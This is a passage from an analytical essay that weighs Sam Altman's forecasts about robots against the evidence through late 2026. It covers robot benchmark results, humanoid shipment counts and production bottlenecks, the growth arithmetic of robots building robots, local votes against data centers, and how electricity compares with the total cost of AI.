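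Later results are also mixed. When Google released the earlier Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, Apollo succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 36% of attempts to screw one in, and 44% of attempts to tie a trash bag, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Screwing a bulb in requires finding where the thread catches, which people do largely by feel, so the gap between the two bulb tasks is about what Brooks would expect. By November, though, the newer model could untie a ribbon bow 70% of the time, up from zero, and its score with pastry tongs had risen from 5% to 100%. Progress that fast is hard to reconcile with a firm barrier, at least for tasks of this difficulty.

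Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds the same acceleration across many benchmarks. Playground ranks robot-control systems by their odds of beating π0, an older model. The leader's odds on precision tasks did not improve measurably in the year to August 2026, then rose 21-fold in three months. Over those three months, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% on the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest. Playground projects that if that pace held for another year, the best system could complete about 90% of the hardest tasks in a prominent test on real robots. That projection extends only three months of data over a year, and Playground also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

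General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system built specially for robots. Brooks had dismissed that possibility too, saying in a remark quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* that "language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." The ranking is evidence against his view, though current language models also learn from images and code, which may be what helps. In another simulated contest, RoboColiseum, four leading general models beat specialized ones at following instructions and judging space but lost to one of them at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a model that recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly with both hands once someone told it to hold the handles. The model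 lacked a piece of common sense about pots that a better language model could plausibly supply.

### Altman's later dates

OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2020 because it thought it could reach general AI faster without robots, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. It stayed involved in robotics through partnerships with 1X and Figure, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*. The new robotics team grew out of research on simulating the physical world and absorbed the staff of Sora, OpenAI's discontinued video app. Its first robots are meant to help build infrastructure, and personal robots would come later.

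In July 2026, Altman gave a new estimate for robots on the podcast Invest Like The Best. He expected a moment like the release of ChatGPT in two to three years, between mid-2028 and mid-2029. According to 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he meant that ordinary people would type an instruction themselves and watch a robot carry it out, rather than see another video of a robot dog. He also said complex physical tasks were one of the things still separating OpenAI's models from general AI.

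A month later, Altman told TIME that OpenAI would build humanoids and that everyone should eventually have a personal robot, Mossalgue reports. According to Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*, he considers the robot's "brain" harder to make than its body. Robots with capable hands still fumble chores, which supports his view, but Brooks would attribute much of that difficulty to touch sensing, and touch sensors are part of the body. humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the robot's design, its first use or who will assemble it.

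In the fall, in an appearance with Fortune, Altman promised a first demonstration of OpenAI's humanoid robot in 2027, but he expected it to take a few more years before robots walk the streets (Ubergizmo, *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027*, 2026). Some headlines overstated this. For example, Сергеева's *OpenAI назвала дату выпуска собственного гуманоидного робота* presents the demonstration as a release date.

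These statements are consistent with the post, which said only that 2027 "may" bring such robots and never said that OpenAI would make them. But they narrow what Altman seems to expect from that year. In 2025 he wrote of robots arriving, while by late 2026 he was promising a demonstration for 2027, with ordinary people using robots a year or two later. He has in effect ruled out the street reading for 2027, and safety is one reason to think he is right. A full-size humanoid stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, and Brooks advises people to keep three meters away from one that is walking, because it can hurt them badly if it falls. Google's new model steers a robot's movements away from people nearby, which helps keep a swinging arm from hitting them but doesn't protect them if the robot falls.

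The home reading is the only one that events in 2027 can still settle. An impressive demonstration by OpenAI would not settle it, for the same reasons that NEO's early chores are hard to judge. It would be enough if robots did most of the washing-up in a few hundred households for months and the maker reported how often a person took over. That is possible by the end of the year if the pace that Playground measured this fall continues, but the dishwasher results from November show that the general models still need to improve a lot.

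## The undated prediction: robots that build robots and data centers that build data centers

Altman expected robots that help make more robots to change the rate of progress itself, because they add to the labor available for making the next ones as well as saving human labor. He supposed that the first million humanoids would go on to run the supply chain that makes more of them. Each round of production would then begin with more workers than the one before, so output would grow exponentially until something other than labor ran short.

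### The arithmetic of the loop

Suppose each robot's labor produces half a robot a year beyond what it takes to replace worn-out ones. If new robots start work at once, the number of robots after t years is

N(t) = N(0) × e^(0.5t)

The stock then doubles about every 1.4 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.5) and grows a thousandfold in about 14, so a million robots become a billion. If the surplus is a tenth of a robot per robot each year, doubling takes seven years and thousandfold growth takes 69. If robots wear out before their labor has produced replacements, the stock shrinks. Altman gave no estimate of the surplus, though it matters far more than the size of the first batch. In the first example, starting with 100,000 robots instead of a million would delay reaching a billion by less than five years.

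Altman also supposed that robots could operate the "entire" supply chain, and the argument depends on their operating all of it. If robots can do only 90% of the labor and people have to do the rest, a fixed human workforce can support at most ten times its former output. At the pace in the example, growth would stall at that limit in under five years. If robots can do 99%, the limit is a hundred times the former output. Employers could raise either limit by hiring people whom robots had replaced elsewhere, but only until all those people were at work. After that, growth would continue only if robots learned the remaining jobs.

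Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published estimates of how fast a complete loop would run. In its paper *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, before robots replaced the workers. They estimated that fully automated factories could then copy themselves about once a year with existing physical technology, and that molecular-scale machines might eventually do so in days or weeks.

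Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* describes a similar estimate by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Binder used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how quickly an economy could reproduce itself if labor were free. He found that it would double roughly every year, even under heavy regulation. These estimates make Altman's conclusion reasonable if his condition holds, but they aren't evidence about when it will hold. Binder assumes free labor from the start, which robots can't yet supply.

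### The first million humanoids

Estimates of how many humanoids exist vary, but all are far below a million. Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), while Omdia, another research firm, counted just over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026). Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids for the first three quarters of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

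In the Chinese industry report *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, Tao and Zhang (2026) put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, while Counterpoint counted about 22,000 worldwide in the same period. The two counts may use different definitions of a humanoid, for example on whether a torso on wheels qualifies.

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projected shipments of more than 50,000 humanoid robots for the full year. Based on Counterpoint's numbers, the world will have built a total of about 70,000 by the end of December, or 7% of Altman's million. The market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts that shipments will pass 510,000 by 2030. If that figure is annual, smooth growth to that level would bring the total to a million during 2030.

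Factories could probably make robots faster if buyers wanted them to. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that the first part to run out would be the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong motion a joint needs. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, and the world's output of the scarcest types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

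Denain and Rivière expect that limit to rise. If a huge surge in demand arrived at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume ordinary factories with human workers and no help from robots. Very dexterous hands would make these numbers harder to reach, because the many small finger joints could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

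Few of the humanoids built so far do the kind of work the loop requires, and reaching the million robots Altman mentions would not start the loop if those robots only greeted visitors. Counterpoint put manufacturing at 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 and warehousing and logistics at 5%, together about 4,000 robots. DIGITIMES reports that growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and other public places. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

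### Robots in robot factories

Robots were helping to build robots long before Altman's post. The Japanese company Fanuc has used its robotic arms to make more arms since 2001, in a factory that can run unattended for weeks. This hasn't led to explosive growth. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025 and that production doubles only about every eight years. Fanuc still buys parts and materials that other companies make with human labor, and it has no reason to build more arms than customers will buy.

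Humanoids have done less. Figure, whose robots loaded parts at BMW, published *BotQ* to announce a factory whose first line could make up to 12,000 robots a year. Inspenet's *Figure AI launches BotQ, the factory where 12,000 robots will be built* reported that the company planned to use its humanoids in the factory for assembly and moving parts. That plan is weak evidence that humanoids do much of the work. Figure later reported that it had shown it could finish a robot every hour, which would be 8,760 a year if the line never stopped. It credited better suppliers, efficient lines and software that runs more than 150 workstations.

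Even if humanoids did all the final assembly of new humanoids, they would save little labor. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, which works out to at least 80 robots per worker each year. Most of the labor in a robot goes into its motors, gears, chips and metals, and into the machines that make those, so a closed loop of robots building robots would have to include all of them.

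Automation in those industries is uneven. In mining, Rio Tinto has run driverless trucks in Western Australia since 2008 and later added driverless ore trains, which staff supervise from Perth, some 1,500 kilometers away. People still maintain the trucks. In a modern chip fab, overhead carriers move the silicon wafers between machines, and hardly anyone touches them. But engineers have to install and repair the machines, and the most advanced of these, ASML's lithography systems, contain around 100,000 parts each. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, took more than three years to go from breaking ground in Arizona to volume production, and a humanoid robot that can carry boxes would not have shortened that by much.

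Data centers depend on electricians, pipefitters and heavy-equipment crews, whose work is hard to automate because every site is different. The closest thing so far to robots building data centers is in the factories that make the computers. *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (Reuters, 2025) describes a plan by Foxconn, the world's largest electronics maker, to use humanoids where it builds AI servers for Nvidia. A Foxconn engineer said the first deployment would involve "fewer than 10" robots on one line (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026, *Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*). At a conference, the company showed the wheeled robots moving parts and fastening screws.

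### From "not that far off" to "within grasp"

Altman has returned to the idea several times. His September 2025 post *Abundant Intelligence* describes a factory that makes a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, but it does not claim that the factory would copy itself. A month earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put the cost of a gigawatt data center at $50 billion to $60 billion, so a gigawatt a week would cost at least $2.6 trillion a year. Altman also complained in the post that other countries were building chip fabs and power plants much faster than the United States, a problem that has more to do with policy than with robots.

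In October 2025, Altman repeated the original line by video at Gitex, a technology fair in Dubai, and called the idea under-discussed. Dayanand's report, *Sam Altman predicts AI will soon build robots and data centres*, describes self-replicating systems that "scale without human supervision", but that phrase is the newspaper's paraphrase. The report directly quotes him as saying only that such data centers "aren't that far off". The newspaper also added the "soon" in the headline.

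A year later Altman went a little further on Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), a podcast episode hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will point its robots at building data centres* (2026) quotes him as calling self-replicating data centers "within grasp". He described AI that controls robots to run chip factories, make turbines or solar panels, and build data centers, but he still gave no date. In 2025 he had also called intelligence too cheap to meter "well within grasp", so the phrase does not necessarily mean that something is close.

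Collison asked whether permits and parts, rather than labor, were holding up data centers. Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts, and that this would solve the shortage "over a long period of time".

This answer about parts is right in the long run, because somebody has to make every transformer and memory chip, and a robot that could do the whole job would add to the supply. The current memory shortage has a different cause, though. "I think the invisible hand is failing right now," Altman said in the same conversation. By his account, memory makers are cautious about building more factories, even when prices are high, because they remember nearly going bankrupt after building too many.

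The shortage is severe. In December 2026, Android Authority reported IDC's estimate that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity (*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). Robots could ease the makers' fears only by making a new fab much cheaper. Most of a fab's cost is its equipment, so the robots would first have to build that equipment.

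Altman's reply leaves out permits. On November 3, 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centers in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Altman had acknowledged the hostility in August, when he told TIME, "Clearly, people hate data centers — right now, at least," as quoted in Tangermann's *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (2026).

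Robots might make permits harder to get. Construction jobs are one of the few benefits a data center brings to a town, and a robot crew would eliminate those jobs but not the noise or the demand for water and power. Companies can build elsewhere, though, and a few dozen local votes won't stop an industry that operates worldwide. Going by Binder's estimate, heavy regulation would slow a self-reproducing economy without stopping it. Collison's objection is therefore strongest for the next several years, and in places where residents have a say.

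### The investment flywheel

One loop in Altman's post is already running. He wrote that the value AI creates had started a "flywheel" of construction, in which current and expected revenue pay for data centers that run better AI, which then earns more revenue. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, described the same cycle in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) and reported more than a billion active users. She also wrote that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped rewrite the software that serves OpenAI's models, which cut serving costs by 20% without any new construction.

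Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It found in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that the capacity to run AI agents rose even faster in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips.

A nine-month doubling is faster than the loop in the worked example, and faster than Forethought's estimates for fully automated factories. But the flywheel grows by taking resources from the rest of the economy, including investors' money, electricity from the grid, and memory that would otherwise go into phones. An industry can outgrow the economy around it for a while, but the size of that economy eventually limits it. Growth in chip sales has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023. A physical loop would produce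 its own workers and equipment, so it could keep growing without taking an ever larger share of everyone else's resources.

Altman's phrase "in some sense" could cover the flywheel, in which revenue from AI helps pay for more data centers. On that reading, his forecast was true when he made it, because this was already happening. But the same is true of any profitable business that uses its revenue to expand, and it would give no reason to expect the sudden change in the rate of progress that he associated with the robots.

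### The cost of intelligence and the cost of electricity

Altman expected automated data center production to bring the cost of intelligence down to "near the cost of electricity". At his figure of 0.34 watt-hours per query, a million ChatGPT queries use 340 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $34 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

OpenAI's prices are much higher than that. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three models in its announcement, to $1.20 per million output tokens (the word fragments that models write). At that price, a million answers of 500 tokens each would cost $600, not counting any charge for reading the questions. If Luna used as much power as Altman's average query, electricity would be about 6% of that $600. This is only a rough check, because Luna may well use less power and OpenAI's price is not the same as its costs.

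Huang's figure of $50 billion to $60 billion for a gigawatt data center gives a similar result. Spread over five years, that is $10 billion to $12 billion a year. Electricity for a gigawatt running all year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour adds about $0.9 billion, which is 7 or 8% of the total. Including interest and staff would lower that share. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimate that energy makes up 2 to 6% of the total cost of training, which includes researchers' pay.

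Electricity is therefore still a small part of what AI costs. If everything else became free, the total cost would fall by a factor of about thirteen. Altman had claimed in "Three Observations" that the price of a given level of AI already falls tenfold every year, so robot-built data centers would add little more than one extra year of that decline.

Automation alone might not deliver even this much. Nvidia's gross margin has been around 70% or higher, so much of the price a data center pays for its chips is Nvidia's profit, and only competition would bring that down. The gap could also close because power became scarce and expensive. Altman was worried about power by October 2025. That month, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he discussed why energy is, in the summary's words, the "binding constraint" on building chips.

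Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average query has held up fairly well for the use he described. He gave no method and did not define an average query, but Epoch AI had independently estimated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical question to GPT-4o in February 2025. Google reported 0.24 for the median text prompt to its Gemini app that August, including cooling and idle machines. Models that reason at length before answering can use far more. Researchers at the University of Rhode Island estimated an average of about 18 watt-hours for a medium-length GPT-5 response, although they had to guess which hardware OpenAI used. At 18 watt-hours each, the power for a million queries costs $1,800.

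The single query has also become a poor unit for measuring AI's power use, because an agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one job. Friar wrote that agents working through Codex produced 99.8% of all output tokens inside OpenAI by July 2026.
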